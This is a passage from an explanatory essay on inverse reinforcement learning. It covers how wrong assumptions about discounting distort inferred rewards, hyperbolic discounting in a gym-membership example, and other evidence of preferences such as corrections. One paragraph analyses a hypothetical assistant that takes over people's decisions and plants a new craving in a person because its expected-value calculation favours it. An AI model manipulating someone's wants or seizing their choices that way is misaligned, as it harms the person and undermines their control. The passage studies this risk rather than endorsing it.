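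Errors about the discount factor work the same way, through reward shaping. In the earlier example of the switch between A and B, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 but the researcher assumes 0.91. A shaping function of 200 in A and 0 in B cancels out at 0.91. At 0.9, it leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every arrival in A, which outweighs the reward of about 1 for staying in B.

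Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. If the assumed transition model or discount factor is at all wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. This result applies to every model of the agent in which behavior depends only on the values of the optimal plan, so making the model more realistic in other respects may not help.

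These results concern the worst case. In both examples, the damage came from rewards hundreds of times larger than anything the behavior suggested, and a method that preferred modest rewards would avoid them. Chan and colleagues' experiments with several simulated biases are more encouraging, because although wrong models of behavior could produce large errors, the errors shrank as the models improved. Researchers should therefore check an inferred reward by slightly varying the assumed beliefs and discount factor, and be suspicious if the reward changes a lot.

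### Joining a gym and not going

Even with a correct model of how an agent makes decisions, its behavior may not narrow down its preferences enough. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that discount hyperbolically, as people often seem to. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At any point before exercising, she can go home (0). She divides the next step's reward by two and the one after by three.

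Before she joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A third type, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Now compare the naive person, who procrastinates, with somebody who simply likes being a member. The second person is also naive and discounts in the same way, but enjoys joining, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Both choose by the softmax rule with a precision of 1:

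| | Procrastinator | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining | −1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Value of the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Joins | 73% | 73% |
| Exercises once a member | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan with a constant discount factor of 0.9 | Join and exercise | Join and go home |
| Joins if members are obliged to exercise | 73% | 62% |

Even a researcher who knows how both people discount and plan can't use their ordinary behavior to tell them apart. To help them over the long run, though, an assistant should encourage one to exercise and leave the other alone. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment of limited length. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different best plan under ordinary, exponential discounting, unless the two forms of discounting treat the first step alike.

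The last row of the table suggests a way to resolve the ambiguity in this case, which is to offer a membership that obliges its holder to exercise. But when the procrastinator joins, she wants to exercise later, and when the time comes, she doesn't. Even if the assistant knew her rewards completely, it would still have to decide which of these wishes to serve, and it couldn't settle that from her behavior.

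### Evidence other than conduct

An assistant that trusts its estimate of someone's reward may also have a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if people pursue their goals imperfectly, a machine that maximizes those goals can do better by making the decisions itself. It may even gain by changing what people want. Suppose an assistant is 99 percent sure that only a person's present wishes count, and sees a 1 percent chance that any new craving it creates would count instead. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 in either case. Creating an easily satisfied craving is worth 9.5 if only present wishes count and 100 if the craving counts instead. Its expected value is about 10.4, so the assistant would create the craving.

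Skalse and Abate recommend testing inferred rewards carefully, acting on them cautiously, and combining behavior with other kinds of data. How much the other data can help depends on the ambiguity.

Asking people to compare finished outcomes removes much of the uncertainty about their planning. Someone who plays chess badly can still say they would rather win than lose, even though their moves might suggest otherwise. A single honest answer would also rule out the reversed explanation of the commuter. Such answers are less informative about the value of outcomes that people misunderstand or have never experienced. Answers are also behavior, so a perverse enough planner could account for them too. To use them, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

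Corrections provide evidence about situations that a person would never bring about alone. If someone stops a robot from throwing away a jar, they probably want to keep it, or they may wrongly believe that it is full. If the robot shows them that the jar is empty and they still stop it, that false belief can't be the explanation. Corrections therefore reveal more about preferences when the person knows what the robot is about to do and what will follow. A missing correction reveals little if the person wasn't watching.

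Evidence about an agent's internal workings could distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in the hand described earlier, but anyone who could read the one Alice was running would know whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win.

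This works only if the quantity labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance. If it represented the chance of losing, the same program would imply the opposite preference. The internal states of a brain aren't labeled, so a researcher would have to establish what a state represents by checking what it responds to and how it affects behavior. For example, the researcher could show Alice hands with known odds of winning and see which internal quantity follows those odds. The researcher would still be assuming that a state that follows the odds is a belief about them, but this seems a more modest assumption than that Alice always plays well.
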